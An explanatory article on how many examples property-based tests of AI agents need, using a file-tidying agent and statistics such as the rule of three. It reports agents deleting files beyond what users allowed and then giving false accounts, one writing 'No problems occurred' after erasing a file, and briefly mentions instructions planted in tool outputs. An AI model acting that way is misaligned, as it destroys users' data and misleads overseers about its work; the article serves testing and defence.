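# How many examples a property test of an AI agent needs, and what to do when one fails

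## Property tests and the agent rules they check

A property-based test, or property test, checks a general rule about software by trying to break it with many randomly generated inputs. Programmers have used the method on ordinary code since 2000. It also suits AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and carries them out through software tools. People who deploy agents often have rules that should always hold, for instance that the agent must not delete files the user never mentioned. To test such a rule, they need to decide how many situations to try and what to do if the agent breaks it. Testing tools commonly stop at 100 situations, but a rule calls for 10,000 or more if breaking it would have serious consequences.

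### The parts of a property test

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, compares a hand-written test with a property test for code that sorts a list. In the hand-written test, the programmer picks one list (1, 3, 2) and checks that the function returns 1, 2, 3. In the property test, the programmer specifies that no element of the sorted list is larger than the next, and the testing library chooses the lists to sort. A hand-written test covers the cases its author thought of, and the author probably had the same cases in mind when writing the function, so the bugs tend to be in other cases.

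A property test checks a rule as written, which may require less than its author intended. The ordering rule, for example, would pass a function that always returned an empty list. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic case, a sorting function that loses some of the duplicates in a list. Its output is always in order, so the test needs another condition to expose the bug, that the output holds exactly the elements of the input.

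A property test checks a *property*, which is a rule that should hold in every situation of a stated kind. A program called the *generator* produces the situations at random, and a *checker*, which can be code, a model or a person, decides whether the rule held. An *example* (some tools say "test case") is one generated situation together with what the tested program did in it. Hypothesis, a widely used property-testing library for Python, repeatedly generates an input, runs the test on it and reports any error. When the test fails on an input, the library also looks for a simpler input that still fails, a step called shrinking.

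Property testing comes from *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), which describes a tool of about 300 lines that checks rules about Haskell programs on random inputs. Programmers have since written versions for so many other languages that Claessen and Hughes gave up keeping a list.

The generator deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it determines which situations the test is likely to try. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. Their generator made random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Random lists are rarely sorted unless they are very short, so 81 of the 100 lists that remained had at most one element. The function passed, but a badly broken version could also have passed on those 81.

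### An agent that tidies files

Take an agent that tidies files. The user names a folder, say Downloads, and gives an instruction, and the agent issues commands to list, move, rename and delete files. The property is that the agent never deletes a file outside that folder.

Agents have reportedly broken this rule in real use. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache* (2026), a user reported that in November 2025 Google's coding agent erased a whole drive while trying to clear one project's cache, and that he could not recover most of the data. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a case even closer to the example, in which a man asked an agent to organise his wife's desktop, allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, and lost a folder with 15 years of family photos.

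Incidents like these are a good source of ingredients for a generator. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. A generator for the tidying agent would vary at least four things, and the collection has something for each:

- The instruction: "tidy up Downloads", "free some space", "remove the duplicates", given at the start of a session or after hours of other work. In 28 of the reports an earlier instruction had dropped out of the model's context, for example when the software compressed a long session.
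- The folder tree: names with spaces, two folders with nearly the same name, a link inside Downloads that leads to Photos, a file literally named "~". A command shell reads an unquoted "~" as the user's home directory, and one agent that tried to delete such a file deleted the home directory.
- The tool outputs, meaning the text that commands send back to the model: a complete listing, a listing cut off halfway, or a document in which an attacker has planted instructions.
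- The errors: permission denied, disk full, file missing. One agent that met a missing header file (a small file that a program needs in order to compile) removed the entire set of compiling tools.

The checker compares the file system before and after the run. Put together, the test looks like this:

```
repeat n times:
    draw a situation from the generator
    build it on a fresh virtual machine
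    before = list of all files, with a fingerprint of each
    run the agent until it stops
    after  = the same list again
    if a file outside the named folder is in "before"
       and missing from "after": record a failing case
```

Starting each example on a fresh machine matters because if the agent deletes something in example 12 and the test program does not restore it, example 13 starts from a damaged directory tree and its result means little.

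Neither the agent's closing message nor a search of its commands is a safe way to check for deletions. Among reports that showed how the agent reacted to the damage, Zhong and colleagues found that it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Searching the commands fails because there are too many ways to delete a file. For example, a search for `rm`, the usual deletion command, misses a line of Python that does the same thing.

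Even when comparing file lists, the tester has to decide what counts as a deletion. If the agent moves a tax return from Documents into Downloads, a checker that looks only at paths will count a deletion, but matching the fingerprints will show that the file still exists. Overwriting is harder to handle, because an agent that truncates a file to zero bytes has destroyed its contents without deleting the file. Overwriting was also more common than deletion among the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues could classify (44% against 39%). A tester who cares about lost data would do better with the property "every file outside the folder is unchanged". The narrower rule about deletion is easier to discuss, so it will serve as the running example.

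Benchmarks, the usual way to measure agents, instead have a fixed list of tasks and typically report the share that the agent completed. An agent can complete a task and break the rule in the same run. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety evaluation for coding agents, includes a task in which the agent must rename some data files by size, using a preinstalled tool that secretly writes junk files elsewhere. One agent tried the tool on copies in a temporary directory, but the tool could still reach the real workspace. The agent renamed the files correctly, and the tool left ten junk files outside the directory the agent had inspected. A score for the renaming alone would have counted this as a success. Conversely, an agent that refuses every instruction satisfies the property because it never deletes anything, but it is useless. Developers therefore need to measure both whether an agent completes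 its tasks and whether it follows the rule.

### The agent and the code around it

"Testing the agent" can mean two things, one of which is testing the harness, the ordinary code that receives the language model's requests and executes them. The harness contains permission filters that block certain commands, schemas that define which arguments a tool accepts, and sometimes a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach. This code is deterministic (the same input gives the same output), and Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* that tests for such components work as they do in other software. A suitable property for the filter is that it refuses every deletion request whose path leads outside the named folder. Such tests are fast. A sample report in Hypothesis' *API Reference* shows 100 examples finishing in 0.09 seconds, and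 at that rate 10,000 would take about nine seconds.

The whole agent, with a live model inside, is harder to test. A session can run to hundreds of rounds, and the tester pays for the model's work in each. The same situation can also end differently on different runs, which property-testing tools were not designed to handle. Hypothesis' *Flaky failures* explains that the library replays a failing input and, if the input passes the second time, raises an error about the test itself. Jing and colleagues include only bugs that always occur on the triggering inputs, and only rules that a test can check without using files, networks or clocks. A tidying agent meets neither condition. *Integrating Hypothesis into SymPy* (Tc, 2023) lists machine learning systems and code with a lot of state as tricky to test with Hypothesis, and the tidying agent is both.

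None of this rules the method out, but it changes what an example is. For code, an example is in effect just the input. For an agent it is the situation plus one particular run. Write $g(s)$ for the probability that the generator produces situation $s$, and $q(s)$ for the probability that the agent breaks the rule in a run that starts from $s$. The *failure rate*, the chance that a random example is a violation, is then

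$$p = \sum_s g(s)\,q(s).$$

For deterministic code $q(s)$ is always 0 or 1, but for an agent it can also be anything in between. Suppose the generator puts a file named "~" into 2% of its situations, the agent mishandles that file in one run out of ten, and nothing else goes wrong. Then $p$ is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one failing example in 500. A test that runs each situation once will usually miss the problem even when the file is there.

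Mocking the model, or replacing it with a stand-in that returns prepared answers, makes tests fast and repeatable again. Kohl and colleagues recommend it for testing how the components fit together. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, objects that such tests exercise "your scaffolding, not your agent", and imagines an update that passes all of them and then runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello". The two positions are compatible, because mocked tests are good evidence about the harness but can't show how the model will use it.

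Neither kind of test can replace the other. Zhong and colleagues traced 218 of their 290 reports at least partly to the harness and 168 at least partly to the model, with many reports in both counts. A filter may refuse every `rm` command it should, over a million examples, while the agent deletes the file through Python. Testers of the whole agent also have to choose whether to leave the filters and the sandbox on. The failure rate describes the product users get if they are on and the model's own tendencies if they are off, and the two rates can differ widely.

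### High-stakes properties

A property is *high-stakes* if a single violation in real use would do serious or irreversible harm. The definition leaves out how likely a violation is, because the test is meant to measure that.

On most people's computers, an agent that deletes files outside the named folder can do serious harm in a single accident. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the victim recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, total or partial, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report serious accidents than minor ones, so these figures probably overstate how bad the typical accident is, and they don't measure how often agents have accidents.

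How much a rule matters depends on where the agent runs. If the agent works on a disposable copy of the user's files and the user approves changes before they reach the originals, the user can reject a stray deletion with a click.

### "Never" and "less often than"

A rule like "the agent does not delete files outside the folder" has two readings. On the "never" reading, no violation is acceptable in any situation the rule covers. On the "rate" reading, violations are acceptable if they occur less often than a stated rate, such as one run in 1,000. Descriptions of property testing tend to mix the two. For example, Maaz and colleagues write that a property should hold for "all (or most) inputs".

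Under the "never" reading, the test can stop at the first genuine violation, because that refutes the property. One violation in a long test may be compatible with the property under the "rate" reading, so the tester has to run all n examples and count the violations.

Whether a rule is a "never" claim or a "rate" claim also affects what the generator should produce. A failure in any situation the rule covers, however unusual, refutes a "never" claim, so it makes sense to load the generator with awkward situations. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* takes this approach, describing inputs chosen to find bugs quickly rather than to form a realistic mix. A "rate" claim, such as one failure in 1,000 runs, has no meaning until someone specifies the mix of situations in those runs. If the generator puts a file named "~" in every second folder, the share of failing cases will be a poor estimate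 of the failure rate for ordinary users, who hardly ever have such a file.

In a rule for an agent, "never" is better read as meaning that the owner will tolerate no violations, so each one counts as a defect that someone has to fix. A language model usually picks its output by random sampling, so the probability of a given bad action may be tiny without being zero, and prompting is unlikely to change that. Often the fix belongs in the harness, because code, unlike an instruction to the model, can rule an action out. For example, the harness can make everything outside the named folder read-only.

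The table gives some further agent properties, with the reading that seems right for each. The rates are illustrations.

| Property | What the checker compares | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not send passwords or keys to an outside address | Recorded network traffic against a list of planted secrets | Never: nobody can take back a leaked key |
| A customer-service agent does not promise a discount that the company does not offer | The agent's replies against the price list | Never, if the company has to honour the promise |
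| The agent's closing message names every file it deleted | The message against the file lists before and after | Rate: an omission in fewer than 1 run in 200 |
| The agent does not search the web to answer a greeting | The log of tool calls | Rate: fewer than 1 greeting in 100 |

The discount row reflects a real risk. Kohl and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist. Code can compare two lists of files, but a person or another model has to judge whether a reply amounts to a promise. Microsoft's Agent-Pex uses a model as the judge. It extracts rules from an agent's own instructions, such as answering "GitHub Copilot" when a user asks its name, and has the model check records of the agent's runs against them. The tool produces scores, such as 95.0, so a tester who wants failing cases has to decide in advance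 which score counts as a violation.

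## Why tests run 100 examples, and when they run 10,000

The usual default is 100 examples, which Hypothesis's developers describe as "balancing total running time against the chance of missing a bug". They chose it for tests that run repeatedly as part of a suite, either on a programmer's own computer or on a continuous integration (CI) server, which reruns the suite whenever someone changes the code. A large project can have hundreds of property tests, and programmers tolerate a two-minute suite more readily than a three-hour one.

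By default, Hypothesis reports an error if a single example takes more than 200 milliseconds, which suggests its developers had fast code in mind. At that limit, 100 examples take 20 seconds and 10,000 take 33 minutes. A two-minute agent session is 600 times as long as the limit.

Hypothesis now runs 100 examples by default, but an older article from the project gives the default as 200, with a one-minute time limit for the whole test. Neither default could be based on the failure rate of the tested code, because that rate differs from project to project.

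The developers call tens of thousands of examples "quite reasonable" for a test that someone runs only once, because the default of 100 may miss uncommon bugs. They have seen Hypothesis find new bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, after several million examples.

Other tools have settled on different numbers:

- QuickCheck stops at 100, and its developers warn that this "may not be enough to find all bugs".
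- Schemathesis, which tests web interfaces, also stops at 100.
- Foundry's *Testing* guide uses 256. Foundry tests smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money.
- jqwik, a tool for Java, runs 1,000.
- Base_quickcheck, which the trading firm Jane Street wrote for the OCaml language, runs 10,000. A comment in the source code, listed under OCaml's *package base_quickcheck*, explains that the tests are much slower on older 32-bit machines, so the developers cut the number to 1,000 there to avoid bogging down CI servers.

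| Tool | Default | Larger number in its documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 100 | Tens of thousands for a one-off test |
| QuickCheck | 100 | 10,000, as an example of a longer test |
| Schemathesis | 100 | 1,000 before a release or in a security assessment |
| Foundry | 256 | 10,000 on a CI server |
| jqwik | 1,000 | None |
| Base_quickcheck (OCaml) | 10,000 (1,000 on 32-bit machines) | None |

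### The chance of seeing a failure

How much a tester gives up by stopping at 100 depends on the failure rate $p$. A random example passes with probability $1-p$. If the examples are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failing case is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Failure rate | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | more than 99.99% | practically 100% |
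| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The same percentages recur because, when $p$ is small, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of failures. That chance is 63% when $np$ is 1 and 95% when $np$ is 3, so a tester who wants to be 95% sure of catching a failure needs about $3/p$ examples. That is 300 examples for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

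In the tidying example, the agent mishandled a file named "~" and failed in one example out of 500. A test with 100 examples would catch this failure 18% of the time, and a test with 1,000 would catch it 86% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the chance of missing it is about two in a billion.

Suppose that 1,000 people each run the tidying agent once a day, and that it deletes a file outside the named folder in one run out of 1,000. On average, one person a day loses a file, yet a test with 100 examples would pass about nine times out of ten. If the agent only left a deleted file out of its closing message at the same rate, its owner might reasonably accept the fault rather than pay for a larger test. But losing family photos is serious enough to be a reason to run 10,000 examples.

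10,000 is an arbitrary number, though. A defect that occurs once in 10,000 runs would still cause one of those users to lose a file every ten days, and a test of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing it.

The formula is only a rough guide for tools that don't draw their examples independently. The Hypothesis library tries to detect when it has run out of new inputs, so a test over the whole numbers from 0 to 19 runs only 20 times. Schemathesis, which uses Hypothesis to generate its inputs, recommends two runs of 500 examples over ten runs of 100, because Hypothesis explores the possible inputs better in a longer run. The two plans would be equally good by the formula, since both have 1,000 examples. Drawing each situation for an agent at random is closer to what the formula assumes.

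### Small tests on each change, large tests at night

Many teams run two tests of the same property, a small one whenever someone changes the code and a large one at night or before a release. The small test gives the programmer an answer within minutes, and the large one looks for rarer failures when nobody is waiting.

Bernstein's *Testing & CI Hardening Reference* describes a software project that runs its property tests in a quick version and a deeper one. Each proposed change triggers the quick version along with other checks, and each job added for this purpose should finish within eight minutes. The deeper version starts at three in the morning, and a failure does not block the next day's changes.

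That last choice makes sense for most bugs, since otherwise one overnight failure could stop everyone's work. For a high-stakes property, it would be safer to let the large test block a release, because the agent could otherwise reach users before anyone notices the failure in the log.

Agents give teams another reason to test on a schedule. Another company often runs the model, so an agent's behaviour can change even when its owner has changed nothing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a scenario in which a support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has quietly updated the model. A test that runs only when someone edits the agent's code would not run between those two days.

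Running a 100-example Hypothesis test 100 times on a CI server tries only 100 inputs by default, not 10,000. On CI, the library computes its random seed, the number that determines all its random choices, from the test function itself, so every run repeats the same examples until someone changes the test or updates Hypothesis or Python.

If a test passed yesterday and fails today on the same inputs, the programmer can look for the cause in today's change. With fresh inputs, the failure might come from an old bug found by chance. Base_quickcheck also fixes the seed by default wherever it runs, so its 10,000 examples are the same each time. According to Foundry's *fuzz testing* page, Foundry draws a new seed for each run unless the user sets one, and the CI configuration in its guide sets a fixed seed.

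Repeating the same situations adds some information when testing an agent, because the agent may act differently each time, but it can't make up for a situation missing from the set. In the "~" example, the generator puts such a file into 2% of situations, so a fixed set of 100 has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of containing none, and then no number of repeats will expose the problem. If the set contains even one, 100 repeats will almost certainly expose the problem, because the agent mishandles the file in one run out of ten. A test with 10,000 fresh situations would include about 200 of these files.

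In Hypothesis, a nightly test with fresh examples takes a few lines of configuration:

```python
settings.register_profile(
    "nightly",
    settings.get_profile("ci"),
    max_examples=10_000,
    derandomize=False,
)
```

The nightly job then has to load this profile. Raising `max_examples` without the last setting would run more examples, but they would be the same ones every night.

### Another calculation that gives 100

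The number 100 also appears in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, for reasons unrelated to the defaults of property-testing tools. AgentAssay is a framework for regression testing, which checks whether a change has made an agent worse. The tester runs the agent many times on one scenario, meaning a fixed input with a rule for judging the result, and measures how often it passes. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in the pass rate takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

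This is roughly right for checking one version of an agent against a fixed mark of 90%. Comparing two versions takes more trials, because chance affects both measurements. Bhardwaj's formula for that comparison is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)]}{\delta^2},$$

where $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the pass rates before and after the change and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The $z$ terms come from the normal distribution and reflect the two error rates ($\alpha$ and $\beta$). With 5% and 10% the squared sum is about 8.56. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 215 trials of each version.

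AgentAssay has three possible verdicts. From the trials it computes a 95% confidence interval, a range of pass rates compatible with the results. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In Bhardwaj's example the agent has to pass at least 85% of the time:

- If it passes 45 of 50 trials, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive.
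- If it passes 90 of 100 trials, the interval still starts at 83%, and the verdict is the same.
- If it passes 180 of 200 trials, the interval starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

The agent passed 90% of its trials in every test, but only the largest test had enough trials to show that the agent met the requirement. A tool that could report only pass or fail would have mislabeled the first two results, which were inconclusive.

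Bhardwaj also describes a sequential test, which reduces the number of trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester keeps a running score that compares two possibilities, such as the agent still passing 90% of the time or having slipped to 80%. In this case, each failed trial adds 0.69 to the score and each passed trial subtracts 0.12. The agent fails if the score reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25, so 20 passes or five failures in a row at the start are enough to end the test. Bhardwaj estimates that an agent still at 90% would need about 52 trials on average.

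100 runs are still too few for a high-stakes property. If the pass rate drops from 90% to 80%, 100 runs will show about ten more failures, which is hard to miss. But a rule that the agent breaks once in 1,000 runs produces an average of only 0.1 failures in 100 runs. By the formula above, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 25,600 runs of each version.

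The two methods also sample different things. AgentAssay repeats a single situation $s$ and so estimates $q(s)$, the chance of failure in that situation, while a property test draws a new situation each time. A hundred trials in a folder without a "~" file won't show how the agent handles a folder that has one.

### What 10,000 agent runs cost

Bhardwaj's figures for the cost of an agent run vary widely. A complex run on a leading model supposedly costs $5 to $15, so a check with 50 scenarios and 100 trials of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Elsewhere Bhardwaj puts the cost of a trial at between one cent and one dollar. The 7,605 trials in *AgentAssay* cost $227, or about three cents each.

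| Cost of one run | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 (average in Bhardwaj's experiments) | $3 | $300 |
| $1 | $100 | $10,000 |
| $5 | $500 | $50,000 |
| $15 | $1,500 | $150,000 |

If a run costs three cents, there is little reason to stop at 100, but at $15 a run most teams could not afford 10,000 even once. A tester can estimate an agent's cost per run by running it a few dozen times and dividing the bill by the number of runs. If each run takes two minutes, 10,000 runs take about two weeks one after another, or a little over three hours if 100 run at once.

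A tester can save money by checking several properties on the same runs and paying for the model only once. If the test program records the files, the network traffic and the agent's messages, the tester can check all 10,000 runs for wrongly deleted files, leaked passwords and omissions from the agent's closing message. The generator still has to produce situations in which the agent could break each rule.

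Testers can also check recorded runs against rules they think of later. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses this to run several kinds of test on old records without running the agent again. But the records only show how the agent behaved when it was recorded, not how it will behave with a new model or prompt.

Bhardwaj also proposes checking how the agent goes about its task, as well as whether each run passes. AgentAssay summarises this behaviour, including the tools the agent used, and compares the summaries between versions. Bhardwaj reports that this had an 86% chance of detecting changes in behaviour where comparing pass rates had no chance. A small test of this kind can show that an agent has changed, which helps testers decide when to run a large one. However, an agent can change its behaviour without breaking any rule, and the comparison won't reveal a rule that the agent has always broken.

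### Diminishing returns

A larger test finds more defects, but each additional defect tends to take more examples to find than the last. Suppose an agent has four defects, which occur in 1 run out of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding each one, a tester needs about 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 examples, respectively. The defects that take the most examples to find are also the ones users will encounter least often.

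Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found a similar pattern in real software. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. They ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time might require doubling the number of machines, and each bug after that might require doubling it again.

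Böhme and Falk used records of their fuzzing runs to calculate how soon each discovery would have come if the fuzzer had produced inputs two, four or eight times as quickly, without renting all those machines. The calculation leaves out the work of coordinating many machines, so the real cost would be higher. They studied ordinary programs, with fuzzers that learn from which parts of the code an input reaches. I can only guess whether defects in agents become harder to find at a similar rate, but I see no reason to expect rare ones to be easy to find.

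In their imaginary case, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it rents 100 times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on twice as many machines as Google would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month. A large test can make the remaining bugs too expensive to find for anyone who has to pay to look for them. It protects less against accidents in normal use, because users run the agent anyway. The 1,000 people who tidy their folders once a day will reach 10,000 runs in ten days.

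The stakes therefore have to justify the extra testing, as they did at Amazon's S3 storage service. S3 held more than 100 trillion objects, meaning stored files and other data, according to *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Kragl and colleagues). A bug that destroyed one object in a billion would have destroyed more than 100,000. When Amazon's engineers wrote ShardStore, new software for the machines that hold the data, they also wrote a much simpler program that was meant to behave the same way. They then used a property-testing tool to check that the two matched (Pierce 2026, *Properties for the People*).

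Amazon could run many examples more easily than the owner of an agent can, because ShardStore is ordinary code and each additional example costs little. Even so, random testing alone couldn't be expected to find a failure that rare. By the $3/p$ rule, a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-billion failure takes three billion examples. The engineers also used other methods, including model checking, which works through a system's possible states systematically instead of sampling them.

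## What a result without failures shows

If an agent gets through 10,000 examples without a failure, its failure rate may be zero, but it may also be 1 in 100,000, since an agent with that rate would pass the same test about nine times out of ten. Passing only rules out rates so high that a failure would almost certainly have occurred.

### The upper bound

To find the upper bound, set $(1-p)^n$, the chance of a clean result, to 5% and solve for $p$:

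$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent passes all 100 examples in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. If it passes all 10,000 examples in a larger test, the bound is 0.02995%. At any failure rate above the bound, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every example.

When $p$ is small, the bound can be estimated without a calculator as $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 examples and 0.03% for 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$.

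Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons to apply the rule when a report gives a complication rate of zero.

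Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, its result is too high. With 20 examples, for instance, it gives 15% instead of 13.9%. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) checked a method for detecting faults in a simulated system. The method wrongly flagged none of 20 healthy components, and they reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate instead of a rate of zero.

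### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method for calculating bounds. If testers use it on many agents, including agents that fail some examples and so get higher bounds, at least 95% of the bounds will be at or above the agent's true failure rate.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound across many tests, not the probability that a particular agent with no failures has a failure rate below the bound. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents on 100 examples each, and every agent has a failure rate of 4%. About 17 will pass every example by luck, and the tester will wrongly report that each of them has a failure rate of at most 3%. The other 983 or so will fail at least once and get bounds above 4%, which are correct. The method is therefore right for more than 95% of the agents, even though it is wrong for every agent that had no failures.

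The 95% is also not the probability that the property holds. On the "never" reading, the property holds only if the failure rate is exactly zero, but a bound of 3% is compatible with a rate of zero, one in a million or 2%. Working out how probable each of these rates is after the test requires specifying how probable it was before.

### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test. The test results then change those probabilities. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, after $n$ examples without a failure, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, or about $3/(n+1)$.

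The Bayesian method with a uniform prior requires almost the same number of examples as the classical method. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, compare the two for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To be 99% confident that the software fails in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the operator needs 4,603 examples without a failure under the classical method and 4,602 under the Bayesian one. The Bayesian result also has the meaning most people want, because its 99% is the probability that the failure rate is within that limit.

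But few people would believe a uniform prior if they thought about it. It implies a 50% chance that the agent breaks the rule in more than half of all situations, and hardly anyone would set up a 10,000-example test for an agent like that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* and show how much a more realistic prior changes the answer. They borrow an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, substances that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so by the rule of three its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one.

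Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that, before seeing the data, a doctor expects the new substance to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. After the same 167 patients, the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three gives a limit about 16 times higher, and the difference comes entirely from the prior.

The owner of an agent could start from the previous version's failure rate in the same way. This is reasonable after a small change to the prompt, but much harder to justify after a change of model, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one never made.

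A uniform prior has another awkward feature: it gives a probability of zero to a failure rate of exactly zero. However many clean examples follow, it can never make "the agent never does this" probable. A tester who thinks the agent may be incapable of the violation has to put some weight $w$ on a rate of zero from the start. If the rest of the prior is uniform, the probability that the rate is zero after $n$ clean examples is

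$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)/(n+1)}.$$

The table gives the result for two values of $w$, and for the case where the tester is sure from the start that any failure rate above zero is below 1 in 1,000.

| Prior weight on a rate of zero | Other rates considered possible | Probability of zero after 100 clean examples | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 100% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 0 to 100% | 50.5% | 99% |
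| 50% | 0 to 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 91% |
| 1% | 0 to 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 9% |

After the same 10,000 examples without a failure, one tester can be practically certain that the agent never breaks the rule, while another thinks the chance of that is only 9%. The result rules out high failure rates for both testers, but it hardly distinguishes a rate well below 1 in 10,000 from zero, because an agent with such a low rate would usually pass the test too. Whether a tester believes the rate is zero or just very low therefore depends mostly on their prior.

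Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) study this probability of a zero failure rate, which they call the "probability of perfection", for software simple enough that it might be perfect. Much of their paper is about the difficulty of stating the prior. I would put very little weight on a zero failure rate for a language model alone. A large weight becomes reasonable if a harness makes the other folders read-only, but inspecting the harness justifies that weight before any examples are run.

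The weight on zero matters most for agents that people will use for a long time. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next $m$ examples are all clean is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 10,000 clean examples, that is 50% for another 10,000 and 1% for another million. The tester in the third row of the table is 91% sure that the rate is zero, so they can expect at least a 91% chance of no violation however long people use the agent. An upper bound alone doesn't provide such a forecast. Littlewood and Wright point out that someone who is 99% confident of a rate below 1 in 1,000 still can't say how likely the system is to run for a year without failing, because the remaining 1% could include very high rates. They call it "dangerously misleading" to treat the rate as if it were 1 in 1,000.

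*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for estimating the failure rate itself after a clean test. They combine the test results with prior assumptions and information about which inputs are likely. With a uniform prior, the average estimate after $n$ clean examples is $1/(n+2)$. For 10,000 examples, that is about 1 in 10,000, a third of the upper bound.

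Using the upper bound can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test could give a false positive as often as once in 4,333 babies. At that rate, and with a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, she had only about a 2% chance of being ill. Winkler and colleagues put the chance at about 5%, using a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test. Assuming the worst about the test had made the disease look less likely. Someone testing an agent could likewise dismiss a real violation by assuming the worst about their checker's false alarms.

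### Choosing the number of examples

It is usually better to fix the number of examples after deciding what failure rate would be tolerable. That depends on the exposure, the number of times the agent will face such situations in real use. If the agent will face $N$ of them in a year and its owner can accept $V$ violations in that time, the tolerable rate is $V/N$, and the number of clean examples needed is about

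$$n = \frac{3N}{V}.$$

If an agent handles a million tasks a day, its failure rate after 10,000 clean examples could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 violations a day. The agent handles 10,000 tasks in about 14 minutes of normal work. Lowering the bound to one in a million, or one violation a day, takes 3 million clean examples. Even at three cents a run, the lowest cost in the previous section, these would cost $90,000. If each run takes two minutes and 100 run at once, the test lasts six weeks.

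| Use of the agent | Violations the owner accepts | Clean examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once a day | 1 in ten years | 11,000 |
| 1,000 tasks a day | 1 a month | 90,000 |
| 1,000 tasks a day | 1 a year | 1.1 million |
| 1 million tasks a day | 300 a day | 10,000 |
| 1 million tasks a day | 1 a day | 3 million |
| 1 million tasks a day | 1 a year | 1.1 billion |

The tidying agent with 1,000 daily users belongs in the second and third rows. After 10,000 examples without a failure, it could still delete a file outside the named folder every three days or so. The same test would be nearly enough for somebody who wrote the agent for personal use and would accept one accident in ten years. These figures assume that the generator produces situations in about the same proportions as users do.

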